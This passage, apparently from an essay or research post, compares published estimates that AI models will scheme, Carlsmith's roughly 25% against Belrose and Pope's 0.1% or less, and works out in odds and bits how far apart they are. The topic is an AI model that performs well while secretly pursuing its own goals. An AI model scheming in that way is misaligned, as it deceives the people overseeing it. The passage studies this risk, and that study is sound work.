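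*Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a similar tension. Goals that would lead to scheming seem alarmingly common, but "this model performs well because it is scheming" seems a rather specific explanation of any particular model's performance. Weighing the two, Carlsmith gives scheming a probability of about 25%, assuming that the model pursues goals and understands its situation. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. They don't make Carlsmith's assumptions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

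Taken at face value, the two estimates correspond to odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, which differ by a factor of 333, or about eight bits. It would be easy to make an error of that size when assuming how many bits it takes to specify a goal or the planning machinery. Success rates for random networks can't reveal such an error, because the networks that researchers can find by drawing weights at random are far too simple to scheme.
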